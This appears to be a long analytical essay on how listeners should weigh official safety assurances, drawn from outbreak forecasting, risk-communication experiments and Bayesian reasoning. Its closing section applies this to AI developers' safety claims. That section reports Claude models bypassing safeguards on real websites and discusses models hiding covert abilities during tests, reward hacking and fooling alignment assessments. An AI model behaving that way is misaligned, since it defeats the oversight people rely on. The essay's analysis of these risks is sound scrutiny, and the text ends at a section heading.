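The nearest evidence comes from a November 2024 workshop reported in *Beyond Traditional Surveillance* (Hoyt, Bergren and colleagues, 2025). The 114 participants, who were public health officials, epidemiologists and modellers, had five minutes per question to forecast Pennsylvania's coming influenza season. Weekly hospital admissions peaked at 4,318, more than three times the highest peak of the previous three seasons. The group had given the range containing that number only a 5 percent chance, compared with 7 percent from a simple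 computer model. Several participants had cited recent peaks of around 1,000. The group did better than the model at forecasting which type of influenza would dominate, and it gave less probability to implausibly small peaks. A new virus would probably be harder to forecast than influenza, which these experts see every year.

Officials could be more or less overconfident than the experts in these surveys. Recchia and colleagues cite research by the psychologist Philip Tetlock in which experts who advised policymakers and appeared in the media more often were more overconfident. They also cite a study of more than 3,500 forecasts by intelligence analysts, who were underconfident, perhaps because they had to answer to superiors for mistakes. Both findings could apply to health officials, who advise policymakers, appear in the media and answer to superiors.

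## Why officials reassure, and what experiments show

Surveys of forecasters measure what experts think, which can differ from what officials say in an assurance. This can happen even when nobody alters the message before release, as the White House did with the EPA's. In 2009 Thailand's health ministry hid the country's first swine flu cases, then explained that it had feared panic and a loss of tourists. Few officials go that far. More often, they pick whichever true statement is most likely to make people behave as they want.

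### Cheap talk

Economists call a message cheap talk when the speaker can send it without penalty, true or false, and the listener can't check it. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) shows that when the speaker knows more than the listener and wants something slightly different, cheap talk reveals only which of several ranges the truth lies in.

Suppose a threat's severity is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 100, and only an official knows it. The public wants to prepare exactly as much as the severity warrants. The official wants it to prepare 10 points less, perhaps to protect the economy. If people took precise numbers at face value, an official who saw a severity of 50 would announce 40. Once people learned to add 10, the official would start announcing 30, and people would soon be unable to learn anything from the numbers.

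Vague words can remain credible where exact numbers can't. If "low" means a severity from 0 to 70 and "high" means 70 to 100, people who hear "low" prepare for the middle of that range, 35, and people who hear "high" prepare for 85. An official who sees a severity of 70 would like them to prepare for 60, which is 25 points from both 35 and 85, so the official has no reason to prefer either word. Below 70 the official does better by saying "low", and above 70 by saying "high". The official therefore uses both words truthfully, even though there is no penalty for lying.

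The wider the gap between what the two sides want, the fewer distinct messages can work. In this example a gap of 1 point allows seven, a gap of 5 allows three, and with a gap of 25 or more the listener learns nothing. The ranges are also lopsided. "Low" covers 70 percent of the scale, so when the speaker dislikes alarm, it narrows things down much less than "high" does. (The CDC rated eight outbreaks in a row "low" for the general public, but its grid could produce that pattern without any wish to reassure.)

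According to MIT OpenCourseWare's lecture notes on cheap talk, a speaker can reveal everything if both sides want the same thing, but the listener should ignore the speaker if one side's gain is always the other's loss. Officials and the public mostly want the same thing in an outbreak, so officials' statements should carry some information.

The model leaves out the consequences of being caught in a lie. In *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*, the economist Navin Kartik describes a continuum from cheap talk to models in which speakers can withhold information but can't lie. Health officials are usually somewhere between the two, since they rarely invent laboratory results but do choose which ones to mention. The model also assumes that listeners know the speaker's bias, which is often unclear.

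### Pressure in both directions

Officials face several pressures to reassure the public. They may fear panic, damage to trade and tourism, or demands for measures they consider useless. In 2009, Britain, China and other countries urged WHO to delay declaring a swine flu pandemic, partly because they expected their publics to call for closed borders. Officials can also lose their jobs over a false alarm. David Sencer, the CDC director who had championed the 1976 vaccination campaign, was out of office within months of its suspension.

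Officials can suffer even more for missing a real threat. China dismissed its health minister over SARS, and an Italian court sentenced six scientists to prison before a higher court cleared them. Agencies that need money or public cooperation also have a reason to stress the danger, as the CDC did when it described its Ebola projections as a call to action.

Reassuring the public is usually safer for an official's career than warning it, because most outbreaks stay small and an official who always warned would nearly always look foolish. Reassurance stops being the safer choice soon after a disaster, when journalists and politicians are looking for the next threat that officials fail to warn about.

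### Do people panic?

Officials who play down a danger to prevent panic are mostly guarding against a rare reaction. In *Panic: Myth or Reality?* (2002), the sociologist Lee Clarke drew on five decades of research into fires, floods, earthquakes and other disasters and concluded that people rarely lose control. They tend to help each other, including strangers. On 11 September 2001, about 99 percent of the people below the impact floors of the World Trade Center got out, most of them in orderly lines on the stairs.

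Officials' fear of panic can itself cause harm. In *Metaphors Matter* (2006), Kathleen Tierney, Christine Bevc and Erica Kuligowski argued that exaggerated reports of looting and violence after Hurricane Katrina led officials to treat survivors as a threat. Two days after the storm, the mayor of New Orleans ordered 1,500 police officers to stop search and rescue and go after looters. Clarke and Caron Chess later called this kind of reaction "elite panic".

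Evidence that panic is rare doesn't rule out hoarding, crowded emergency rooms or mass departures, because sociologists usually define panic narrowly, as a wild flight in which people forget everyone else. Hundreds of thousands of people left the Indian city of Surat within days of a plague outbreak in 1994. Leaving may have been sensible for each of them, but it could have spread the disease. Most of the research also covers sudden disasters that end within hours or days, so it may not apply to epidemics, in which the danger lasts for months and comes from other people.

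Finance is an exception because an official who sounds worried can increase the danger itself, whereas describing a virus accurately doesn't make it more infectious. If a central banker's worry leads depositors to expect others to withdraw their money, they have good reason to withdraw first, which can cause a bank run.

### The case against over-reassurance

The best-known critics of official reassurance are Peter Sandman and Jody Lanard, who have advised governments and agencies on how to talk about risk. Lanard told Quartz in February 2020 that officials should try to make the public as afraid as the officials are themselves. By that standard, an official who privately prepares for a pandemic while telling everyone else to stay calm has failed, even if no pandemic comes.

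They also object to the way officials talk about containment. In *Risk Communication about Containment* (Lanard and Sandman, 2020), published on 4 February, they argued that attempting containment signals that it can succeed. People who see officials tracing contacts and screening travellers assume the aim is to stop the virus, when it may only be to slow it. If the virus spreads anyway, they are shocked and unprepared, and they blame the government for breaking a promise it never quite made. Lanard and Sandman wanted officials to warn people in advance that containment would probably fail but was worth trying because it bought time. Quartz gives the example of Singapore, where a minister called community spread an "eventuality" on 7 February.

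An implied promise can also give officials a reason not to look for bad news. For weeks during the 2009 flu pandemic, Britain tested people with symptoms only if they had visited an affected area or had contact with a known case. Officials kept saying that there was no sustained spread in the community, but this reasoning was circular because the testing rule excluded people who had caught the virus from unknown cases. European agencies repeated the same reasoning in February 2020.

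Lanard and Sandman were right about most of the world in 2020, but New Zealand stopped local transmission that June and had very little for the next year. "Containment may help but probably only a little" would have been too pessimistic there. Their warning applies much better to influenza and other viruses that spread before people feel ill than to SARS or Ebola.

In May 2026 Sandman applied the same ideas to the Hondius outbreak in *Hantavirus Uncertainty in the Wake of COVID* (Sandman, 2026). He advised experts to agree first that it was natural to see the outbreak as a repeat of COVID-19, and only then to explain why they didn't expect one. He wanted every reassuring message to include a "verbal asterisk" admitting that a new mutation was possible though unlikely. He also pointed out that officials gave a double message when they said there was little to worry about but sent staff in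 protective suits to meet the ship. He recommended telling people openly that the precautions were probably excessive, and that officials had chosen them because they might be wrong about the risk.

The CDC's assurance that the risk was "extremely low" held up, and Sandman's version would have too, because he also expected the outbreak to stay small. But his advice rests mainly on professional experience, which doesn't show whether listeners would have trusted an official more for following it.

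### The case for sounding sure

Needless fear does damage. In October 1995 British regulators correctly warned that some contraceptive pills doubled the risk of blood clots, from about 1 in 7,000 to 2 in 7,000. Many women stopped taking the pill, and researchers later linked the scare to about 13,000 additional abortions in England and Wales the next year. A firm statement that the risk was still very small would probably have prevented much of the harm.

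Opponents can also exploit stated doubt. Tobacco companies did so for decades, and one company's executive wrote in a 1969 memo that "doubt is our product". *The Evolving Field of Risk Communication*, a 2020 review, cites researchers who argue that communicating uncertainty may do more harm than good. Stavrova, Kleinberg and colleagues (2024) found that expressions of uncertainty hindered the spread of science messages online, so hedged messages may also reach fewer people.

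The best experimental support for firm assurances comes from *Cry Wolf or Equivocate?*, in which players of a simple game used forecasts to decide whether to pay for protection against a possible loss. Firm recommendations worked better at getting players to carry on as usual, and probabilities worked better at getting them to take precautions. Most assurances amount to advice to carry on as usual, so this result favours stating them firmly. However, a forecast that included both a recommendation and a probability had most of the benefit of each, so officials can use both.

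### Does admitting uncertainty cost trust?

Researchers have studied this question many times, usually by showing people slightly different versions of a short text. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) reports four online experiments with 4,249 people. In one, everyone read that Britain had an estimated 1,484,000 unemployed people. One group saw only that figure, another also saw a range from 1,413,000 to 1,555,000, and a third also read that the figure "could be somewhat higher or lower".

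In *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*, Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (2023) repeated the test during the first months of COVID-19. They told 10,519 people in 12 countries that about 17 percent of infected people in their seventies needed hospital care, and gave only some of them a range of 10 to 34 percent. They then showed 2,309 people in Britain either the current number of daily deaths or a forecast for the following week.

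The table shows the change in trust compared with people who saw no caveat. The unit is the standard deviation, which measures how much people's answers vary. Researchers usually call 0.2 a small effect and 0.5 a medium one.

| Experiment | Caveat | Trust in the figure | Trust in its source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Van der Bles and colleagues, four experiments pooled | Range | −0.15 | −0.03 (not significant) |
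| Van der Bles and colleagues, four experiments pooled | Words | −0.55 | −0.21 |
| Kerr and colleagues, 12 countries | Range | −0.11 | No significant effect |
| Kerr and colleagues, 12 countries | Words | −0.19 | −0.09 |
| Kerr and colleagues, Britain | Range | No significant effect | No significant effect |
| Kerr and colleagues, Britain | Words | −0.25 | No significant effect |

Giving a numerical range barely reduced trust in the source, even when the figure was a forecast. A vague admission of doubt reduced trust more, which is a problem for Sandman's verbal asterisk because it contains no numbers. In the first weeks of an outbreak, though, an official may have no defensible range to give.

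Van der Bles and colleagues also ran their test on the live BBC News website, where 1,531 readers answered questions about an article on unemployment. Adding a range of 3.7 to 4.1 percent to the headline rate of 3.9 percent made readers slightly less sure of the number, but they trusted it and the statisticians just as much.

Later findings are mostly consistent with this. *The impact of uncertainty communication on trust in its sources* (Dries, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) combined 28 studies and found that communicating uncertainty had no overall effect on trust in the source. Of the 28 studies, 23 found no effect in either direction. *A Meta-Analysis Synthesizing the Effects of Three Uncertainty Types in Science Communication* (Guo, Liu and Chen, 2025) combined 43 articles and found that admitting gaps in knowledge raised credibility very slightly, by 0.09, while reporting disagreement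 among experts did not change it.

An average effect of zero can hide opposite reactions. *The effect of uncertainty communication on public trust depends on belief–evidence consistency* (Dries, McDowell and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments, with 600 and 1,001 people, on COVID-19 vaccines and extreme weather. Caveats lowered trust among readers who already agreed with the evidence and raised it among those who disagreed. If the same holds in an outbreak, an official who says the risk is low and admits doubt should gain trust among frightened people, as Sandman expects, but may lose some among people who were never worried.

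Confidence levels are harder to disclose, because admitting low confidence can reduce trust. *Effects of communicating scientific uncertainty on trust and decision making* (Schneider, Freeman and colleagues, 2022) reports three experiments with a total of 6,489 people. Those who read that the evidence was of low quality trusted and used the information less. Labelling the evidence as high quality made no difference compared with no label, so people seem to assume that evidence is good unless told otherwise. An agency with low confidence in its rating can therefore avoid losing trust by leaving the confidence level out, so listeners have good reason to ask for it.

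### When the assurance turns out wrong

The studies above measured trust before anything had gone wrong. Batteux, Bilovich and colleagues (2022) added a second stage in *Negative consequences of failing to communicate uncertainties during a pandemic*. In November 2020 they asked 328 British adults to imagine a government representative announcing a COVID-19 vaccine. Half read a firm statement that it was 60 percent effective. The rest read that it was 50 to 70 percent effective, that the data did not allow a more precise estimate, and that it would "hopefully" reduce infections. Everyone then learned that the best research put the figure nearer 40 percent.

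Both groups trusted the representative equally at first. After the bad news, trust fell in both, but it fell further among those who had read the firm statement, by 0.34 standard deviations. Their wish to be vaccinated also fell further. The cautious statement helped even though its range had also been wrong. But it differed from the firm one in several ways, so the experiment can't show whether the range, the explanation or the modest tone was responsible.

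Dries, McDowell and colleagues, in *When evidence changes*, tested something closer to a false reassurance. Their 800 participants read a fictitious health authority's statement that a new vaccine was not linked to inflammation of the heart muscle, a claim that later evidence overturned. Communicating uncertainty at the start again reduced the loss of trust in the authority. Stedtnitz, Szewach and Johns (2024), in *Public reactions to communication of uncertainty*, found a similar benefit for confidence in a vaccine when results were worse than expected but within the range people had been shown.

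Even so, an official who cared only about being trusted might choose to sound certain. Suppose giving a range lowers trust by 0.03 every time, as van der Bles and colleagues estimate, and prevents a loss of 0.34 whenever the statement turns out wrong. Giving a range then raises trust on average only if more than about 9 percent of statements turn out wrong. The comparison is rough, because it mixes different experiments and the 0.03 drop may be zero. But it suggests that the main argument for stating uncertainty is that people make better decisions when they know about it. The gain in trust may be too small and too rare to persuade an agency whose assurances usually hold.

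### From a survey to a real outbreak

These experiments randomly assigned people to different messages, so we can be fairly sure what caused the differences in their responses. They are much weaker evidence of how people behave when frightened, because no participant had a sick parent, a closed workplace or a history with the agency. According to Reporterzy.info's *How to reliably report uncertain data* (2026), 27 of the 28 studies that Dries and colleagues combined in 2026 used fictitious texts, and 15 named no particular author. Almost all measured trust immediately after people had read one message.

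A real outbreak also brings dozens of messages over several months. Gretton and Mastroianni (2025), in *Uncertainty communication, trust and health promotion*, knew of no research on whether repeated admissions of uncertainty affect trust. Such admissions might teach people to expect changes, or they might wear people out. Experiments with a single message also leave out the rival politicians and commentators who would quote an official's doubts out of context, so they can't settle the strongest objection to candour.

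Participants in these experiments mostly report what they think or intend, which may not match what they would do. The texts they read also rarely resemble an official assurance such as "the risk to the public is low". Most of the texts contain a number that can be given with a range, whereas an official assurance usually contains no number.

### False alarms and later warnings

Officials often worry that people will ignore the next warning if this one proves false. LeClerc and Joslyn (2015), in *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making*, tested this with a game in which 354 people used temperature forecasts and advice to decide whether to salt a town's roads (participant count from InsuranceNewsNet's *Bad Weather Warnings Most Effective If Probability Included, New Research Suggests*). People who received more false alarms followed the advice less, but the effect was moderate,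 and lowering the rate slightly made no significant difference. Very low false-alarm rates also led to worse decisions. Adding the probability of frost improved compliance and decisions.

Evidence from real tornadoes is mixed. For *Cry Wolf Effect?* (2019), Lim, Liu and Egnoto surveyed residents of the southeastern United States and found that a county's actual rate of false alarms did not predict whether people took shelter. Residents thought the warnings were more accurate than they were. But in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter compared areas across the country and found more deaths and injuries where false alarms were more common. Casualty records are better evidence of behaviour than survey answers, although areas with many false alarms may also differ in other ways.

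Repeated false alarms can make people stop responding to warnings. The mayor of Carnation, a small town in Washington state, told Nautilus for *Crying Wolf in an Age of Alarms* that sirens went off by mistake so often that residents stopped going to the evacuation site. But pandemic warnings are much rarer than sirens or frost forecasts, so one false alarm every few years may weaken the response to the next warning less than officials fear.

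### Disclosing a conflict of interest

Disclosing an official's stake in keeping people calm could backfire, judging by an experiment in *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005). People estimated the value of coins in a jar that they could see only briefly and from a distance, with help from an adviser who had a better look. Some advisers earned more if the estimate was accurate, and others earned more if it was high. Advisers paid for high estimates exaggerated, and they exaggerated more when the estimators knew about the conflict of interest. Those estimators discounted the advice, but not enough to offset the extra exaggeration.

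Cain and colleagues suggest two reasons why advisers who disclose a conflict of interest may give more biased advice. Advisers may feel that misleading a listener is acceptable once the listener has been warned, and they may exaggerate their advice because they expect the listener to discount it. Cain and colleagues found evidence for both in *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2011).

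Laboratory results on disclosing conflicts of interest are inconsistent. Cain and Banker (2020) argue in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?* that disclosure works best in experiments that make the adviser's lying unrealistically obvious. An official who sincerely misjudges a risk because of a conflict is harder to spot. Sunita Sah and Loewenstein argue that mandatory disclosure can also help when advisers can choose whether to take on a conflict. In their research, described in the Association for Psychological Science's *No Conflict*, advisers knew how many dots a grid contained and could earn more by misleading people who saw only part of it.

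A minister responsible for both an industry and the public's safety has no such choice unless the government changes the job. Britain did so after BSE, moving food safety from the agriculture ministry to a new body, the Food Standards Agency, in 2000.

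## How to weigh an assurance

Listeners usually have some idea of how an outbreak will end before any official speaks, if only because most outbreaks stay small. How far an assurance should change their minds depends on how often officials would say the same thing just before a disaster. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of new evidence, gives

odds of containment after the assurance = odds before it × likelihood ratio

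The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the assurance is if the hazard will stay contained than if it will escape.

### What an assurance adds

Suppose that 95 percent of outbreaks of some kind stay contained, so the odds of containment are 19 to 1. Officials reassure the public in 98 percent of the outbreaks that stay contained and in 80 percent of those that escape. The likelihood ratio is 98 divided by 80, or about 1.2, so an assurance raises the odds to about 23 to 1. A listener who was 95 percent sure of containment should now be 96 percent sure.

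If the same officials decline to reassure, the listener should react much more strongly than to an assurance. They decline in 2 percent of contained outbreaks and 20 percent of escapes, so declining is one-tenth as likely when the outbreak is contained. This lowers the odds of containment to 1.9 to 1, and the listener's belief in containment should drop from 95 percent to about 66 percent.

A body that nearly always reassures is therefore most informative when it doesn't. Myers (1998) makes a similar argument about foreign policy in *When biased advice is a good thing*, building on earlier work by Randall Calvert. When advisers with a known bias recommend something unexpected, a leader learns more than a neutral adviser could convey. Nancy Messonnier's warning of 25 February 2020 was such a signal, because it came from an agency that had been calling the risk low for weeks. These signals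 are rare, though. In 1,000 of the invented outbreaks, officials would decline to reassure only 29 times. Ten of those 29 outbreaks would escape, but so would 40 others about which officials had been reassuring.

The frequent small rises and rare large falls in belief average out to no change. Overcoming Bias' *Calibrate Your Ad Response* applies the same rule to car advertisements: if seeing one improves your opinion of a car, not seeing one should lower it. Likewise, someone who feels calmer after every assurance should feel more worried when officials fail to give one.

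In the extreme case the ratio is exactly 1. In a 2022 Astral Codex Ten post, the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander imagined a security guard who has learned to assume every noise is the wind. The guard is right 99.9 percent of the time, but a rock with "THERE ARE NO ROBBERS" written on it would be right just as often. Alexander's main worry was that listeners count the same evidence twice. They start out confident because most outbreaks fizzle, then grow more confident when an expert agrees, even though the expert relied only on the same fact.

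A higher ratio matters most to people who have reason to doubt containment in the first place:

| Belief in containment before the assurance | After, with a ratio of 1.2 | With a ratio of 3 | With a ratio of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 96% | 98% | 99.7% |
| 80% | 83% | 92% | 99% |
| 50% | 55% | 75% | 95% |

Nobody has measured this ratio for a real health agency. Measuring it would take a full record of what officials said before both the outbreaks that escaped containment and those that didn't. Listeners have to estimate the ratio by asking whether the officials would have said the same thing if the hazard had been about to escape.

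### What raises the ratio

Officials can treat a dangerous outbreak differently only if they can recognise it, which is easier when someone has already measured how the hazard behaves. When Thomas Frieden promised that Ebola would not spread widely from Dallas, doctors already knew that it passes mainly to people who care for very sick patients. British ministers had only an analogy with scrapie when they vouched for beef in 1990.

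Direct evidence about the current outbreak should count for more than a lack of bad news. If a search would detect human-to-human transmission 95 percent of the time, finding none is 20 times as likely when there is no transmission as when there is, but only 1.25 times as likely if the search would detect it 20 percent of the time. Officials dealing with the Hondius had a passenger list and could check nearly everyone at risk, whereas the ECDC's "very unlikely" assessment of 14 February 2020 relied on tests that mostly excluded people without a known link to the outbreak. Knowing the pathogen well does not make up for poor access to patients, as Guinea's Ebola epidemic showed in 2014.

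Officials are also more believable if they have had quick feedback on many similar judgments. Daniel Kahneman, who had long studied experts' mistakes, and Gary Klein, who had studied their successes, agreed on two conditions for trusting an expert's intuition in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009). The environment must be regular enough to provide reliable cues, and the expert must have had the chance to learn those cues through long practice with rapid, clear feedback. Nurses in intensive care units for newborns meet both conditions. Some could detect dangerous infections before blood tests did, although at first they couldn't explain how. Experts who make long-term political forecasts meet neither condition, and they did no better than untrained newspaper readers.

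The same person can be skilled at one task and not at another, which Kahneman and Klein call fractionated expertise. Weather forecasters, for example, predict rain better than hail. An epidemiologist who has traced contacts in twenty outbreaks has had plenty of feedback on tracing contacts, but very little on which new viruses cause pandemics. The feedback can also mislead, because an outbreak that dies out by luck looks like a success for the control measures.

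How sure an official sounds is a poor substitute for such a history. Kahneman and Klein point out that people's confidence often depends on how consistent their information is, not how good it is, so evidence that is both repetitive and flimsy can make them very sure. The repeated early reports from Wuhan of no human-to-human transmission were evidence of this sort. (Kahneman and Klein were writing about intuition, and agencies do follow written procedures, but the CDC describes its choice of risk levels as a "subjective assessment".)

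The ratio is also higher when whoever gives the assurance is independent of whoever makes the hazard. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, cites a comparison of published studies of new cancer drugs, in which 38 percent of the studies funded by nonprofit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5 percent of those funded by drug companies. Some of the gap could arise because companies choose to study their most promising drugs, but a reader still learns less from a company's favourable result. The FAA had a similar problem with the 737 MAX because it depended on Boeing for much of its information, and the problem arises again when AI companies vouch for their own models.

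A good assurance includes a condition that would change the assessment. In June 2026, Richard and colleagues rated the Ebola risk to Americans low for three months and listed developments that could alter the rating. Such conditions matter partly because, without them, nobody can show that the speaker was wrong. The journalist Tom Chivers, writing in UnHerd in April 2020, admitted that an article headlined "China's coronavirus will not be the next Black Death" had committed its author to almost nothing. Chivers then made three dated forecasts, including a 65 percent chance of fewer than 50,000 confirmed COVID-19 deaths in Britain by April 2021. The toll passed that figure before the end of 2020. The forecast failed, but it was more useful than the headline because readers could check it.

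Finally, officials' actions should match their words. Boeing was redesigning the MAX's software while publicly vouching for the aircraft, which is hard to reconcile with a belief that nothing was wrong. But sending staff in protective suits to meet the Hondius did not contradict a "low" risk rating, since people can sensibly take precautions against a small risk. Even when actions match words, they show only that the speaker is sincere. John Gummer offered his own daughter a beefburger, which is good evidence that he believed beef was safe but almost no evidence that he was right.

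These factors overlap, so a listener shouldn't raise the ratio separately for each one. For instance, officials with good access to patients will usually also have better measurements of the disease.

### When experts agree or disagree

Official bodies sometimes contradict each other, as MSF and WHO did over Ebola in Guinea. The philosopher Goldman asked how a layperson could reasonably choose between two experts without becoming one. He considered five kinds of evidence: the arguments each side makes, how many other experts agree, credentials and ratings, interests and biases, and past record.

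Laypeople often can't judge experts' arguments directly, but they may notice when one expert answers the other's points and gets no answer in return. In 2014 WHO was right that Guinea still had relatively few cases, but this did not answer MSF's point that they were widely scattered. Goldman warns that such evidence is delicate, because a practised debater can seem better informed than a real expert.

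Agreement among many experts is weaker evidence than it looks if they copy one another. Suppose ten agencies each give an assurance with the ratio from the first example, 98 to 80. If they reached their views independently, the ratios multiply to about 7.6, and a 95 percent belief in containment rises to 99.3 percent. If nine of them just repeat the first, the belief rises only to 96 percent. Goldman shows that a second expert adds evidence only if that expert is more likely to agree with the first when the first is right than when the first is wrong. National agencies in early 2020 probably added little to one another's assurances, because they largely relied on the same information.

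Coady objects in *When experts disagree* that Goldman's principle is not always true. It might fail, for example, if followers are good at choosing whom to follow, because their choice would then be evidence that the leader is reliable. A small agency's decision to repeat WHO's rating could therefore be slightly informative, but ten agencies repeating it would not be as informative as ten separate investigations.

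Goldman thinks experts' past records may be the best evidence a layperson can get. Only an astronomer can predict an eclipse a century ahead, but anyone outside on the right day can check the prediction. Laypeople can check a containment forecast in the same way if it includes a date. But health agencies rarely publish records of how accurate their assurances were, so this evidence is usually missing. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* doubts that laypeople can reliably improve their judgments by assessing rival experts at all.

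### Acting on a small chance

Deciding that an assurance is probably true does not settle what to do about it. A precaution is worth taking when

probability of the harm × loss that the precaution would avoid > cost of the precaution

Suppose the managers of a hospital accept the assurance in the first example and put the chance of escape at 4 percent. They can buy extra masks and gowns for $2 million. If the outbreak escapes, the equipment will prevent $150 million of losses from closed wards and sick staff. The expected saving is 4 percent of $150 million, or $6 million, which is three times the price. The managers should therefore buy the equipment, even though there is a 96 percent chance that the officials are right and it will go unused.

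The purchase would stop being worthwhile only if the chance of escape fell below 1.3 percent, or odds of 74 to 1 against. Raising the odds from 19 to 1 to that level would take an assurance with a ratio of nearly 4. The one they heard had a ratio of 1.2, so it should not have affected their decision.

In the formula, the loss is only the part that the precaution would prevent, and the cost includes any harm the precaution does. Joseph Califano became US health secretary in January 1977. In the introduction to Neustadt and Fineberg's *The Swine Flu Affair*, he recalls having to decide within two weeks whether to release influenza vaccine that the government had withheld because of Guillain-Barré syndrome. Making the swine flu vaccine had cost money, but injecting it also injured people, so justifying the injections took a higher probability of a pandemic than justifying production did.

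The rule does not justify buying masks after every alarming report. By the rough estimate given earlier, between 0.2 and 1.2 percent of the outbreaks WHO reports become pandemics, which is below the hospital's threshold of 1.3 percent. The managers would need either some sign that this outbreak was worse than usual or a cheaper precaution.

Keeping belief and action separate also removes a reason to exaggerate, because an official who believes the chance is 4 percent can say so and still recommend the masks. In *Philip E. Tetlock on Forecasting and Foraging as a Fox (Ep. 93)* (Conversations with Tyler, 2020), Tetlock discussed public health experts who overstate a threat because they consider underestimating it the worse mistake. He thought such experts had stopped forecasting and were trying to influence behaviour. He also expected people to stop listening to forecasters who announced a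 30 to 50 percent chance of a new human virus each year and were repeatedly wrong.

### Alexander's argument about COVID-19

Alexander applied this reasoning to the pandemic in *A Failure, But Not Of Prediction* (Slate Star Codex, 2020). On 20 February 2020, Tetlock's superforecasters gave a 3 percent chance that there would be more than 200,000 cases a month later, and there were. The American stock market had reached a record high that month. Since some of the best forecasters in the world had missed the pandemic, Alexander concluded that it had been very hard to predict and that journalists and experts deserved little blame for missing it.

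Alexander blamed them instead for treating "we have no proof of a disaster" as "there will be no disaster". Someone who put the chance of a devastating pandemic at 10 or 20 percent should have compared costs and benefits, and would have found that even tough measures such as quarantine and social distancing were worthwhile. Chivers made the same point with Russian roulette, which people refuse to play despite an 83 percent chance of surviving. Chivers also explained why officials and journalists keep quiet about a 10 percent risk. If they warn people and are right about the odds, they will still look foolish nine times out of ten.

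Alexander's evidence that people can agree on a probability but act differently came from a survey about cryonics, the practice of freezing people's brains after death in the hope of reviving them later. Frequent users of a forum on probabilistic reasoning, many of whom had paid for cryonics, gave it a 12 percent chance of working. People with no interest in cryonics gave it 15 percent, so the forum users who signed up evidently did not do so because they were more optimistic.

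Alexander's best example is the journalist Kelsey Piper, who wrote on 6 February 2020 that the virus probably wouldn't become a "nightmare pandemic" but that nobody could rule it out. Piper later urged readers to stock up on essentials, which was the right advice even though the forecast was wrong. Picking out people who gave good advice risks survivorship bias, as Chivers acknowledged about similar examples. Alexander partly guards against this by including the sociologist Zeynep Tufekci, who warned about COVID-19 but had also warned about Ebola in 2014, when the worst did not happen.

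*A failure of prediction?*, a pseudonymous post from 2020, argues that the forecasts themselves were unreasonably low. It lists ten ways in which the virus could have escaped control, such as spread before symptoms or unnoticed outbreaks in countries with weak health systems. If each had only a 5 percent chance and all were independent, the chance of at least one happening would be about 40 percent. They were not fully independent, though, and the author's early estimate of 80 percent can't be checked because the post appeared after the pandemic had begun.

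Evidence with a clear date supports the objection better. In a defense of epidemiologists on Windows on Theory, the computer scientist Boaz Barak noted that Imperial College had estimated an R0 of 2.6 by 25 January. On 4 February, according to the pseudonymous post, Imperial's Neil Ferguson said that health workers were probably detecting only a quarter of cases outside China. With three-quarters of cases undetected and each one infecting more than two others, containment was unlikely. The superforecasters' 3 percent covered only cases within one month, so it allowed for a slower pandemic, but it still looks too low.

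The objection matters because the precaution rule depends on how likely the harm is. Stocking up on masks was worthwhile even at a 3 percent chance. A measure costing a tenth of the loss it would avoid was worthwhile at 20 percent but not at 3, so a government that believed the superforecasters and fully followed Alexander's advice could still have rejected that measure.

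## AI developers' claims about the safety of their systems

The companies that build the most capable AI models now publish their own safety assurances. Governments and customers have to use these assurances to decide which precautions to take, usually with much less outside information than a hospital manager has about a virus.

Developers give these assurances in long documents such as system cards and risk reports. A system card is released with a new model and describes how the developer tested it and what the tests found. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, for example, covers safety tests before release, "reward hacking" (passing a check by cheating instead of doing the task) and misalignment (behaviour or aims that conflict with what the developer intended). A risk report covers a company's models over a period and rates the danger that remains after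 safeguards. Some risk reports contain a safety case, a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

Much of the public record is about Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, because it has published more about its own failures than its rivals have. This difference in disclosure is not evidence that its rivals have failed less.

### What developers claim, and on what evidence

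Developers mostly claim that a model lacks a dangerous ability, that safeguards will stop misuse or misbehaviour, or that the remaining risk is very low.

Anthropic's risk report of August 2026 states, "Models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities," meaning that its models probably couldn't carry out a harmful plan without leaving signs that a monitor would catch. According to the blogger thezvi's claim-by-claim review, *Anthropic Risk Report*, the evidence comes from tests in which the models did badly at reasoning without writing it down, leaving things out of their written reasoning, and disguising what they were doing. The blogger accepts the claim for now, but points out that a model with strong covert abilities might also recognise a test and hide those abilities during it.

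A developer's claim about what its AI can do also depends on where the developer sets the threshold. One of Anthropic's thresholds for weapons risk used to cover AI that could "significantly help" people trying to build novel weapons. It now covers AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human experts, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The August report concludes that the company's models may help such people significantly but do not meet the new threshold. Both conclusions may be accurate, but someone told only that the models are below the threshold would not learn that they may provide significant help.

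In October 2026 Anthropic said that, after its models had misbehaved on real websites, it had built tools to detect and block such behaviour and tested them on the cases it had found. The tools "successfully blocked all of them", according to The Tribune's *Anthropic restricts internet access in internal AI evaluations after Claude bypasses safeguards*. This shows that the tools work on the incidents that prompted them, but it is much weaker evidence that they would stop new ones. Even on ten new cases, a tool that missed a quarter of all attempts would have about a 6 percent chance of blocking all ten. Anthropic evidently didn't think the result was enough either, because it kept restrictions on live internet access until it could establish that its safeguards were reliable.

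The third kind of claim is the closest to a health agency's rating. Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* on Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, concluded that the risk of the model's own misaligned actions contributing to a catastrophe was "very low but not negligible". Anthropic argued that earlier models and its training methods gave little reason to expect a dangerous model. It also argued that its alignment assessment, a set of tests and reviews for misalignment, found no dangerous and coherent goals, and that the model was too unreliable at complex tasks to have undermined that assessment.

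The parts depend on each other. If the model could fool the assessment, a clean result would mean little, just as a lack of reported COVID-19 cases meant little in February 2020, when hardly anyone was testing.

### When Anthropic declined to reassure

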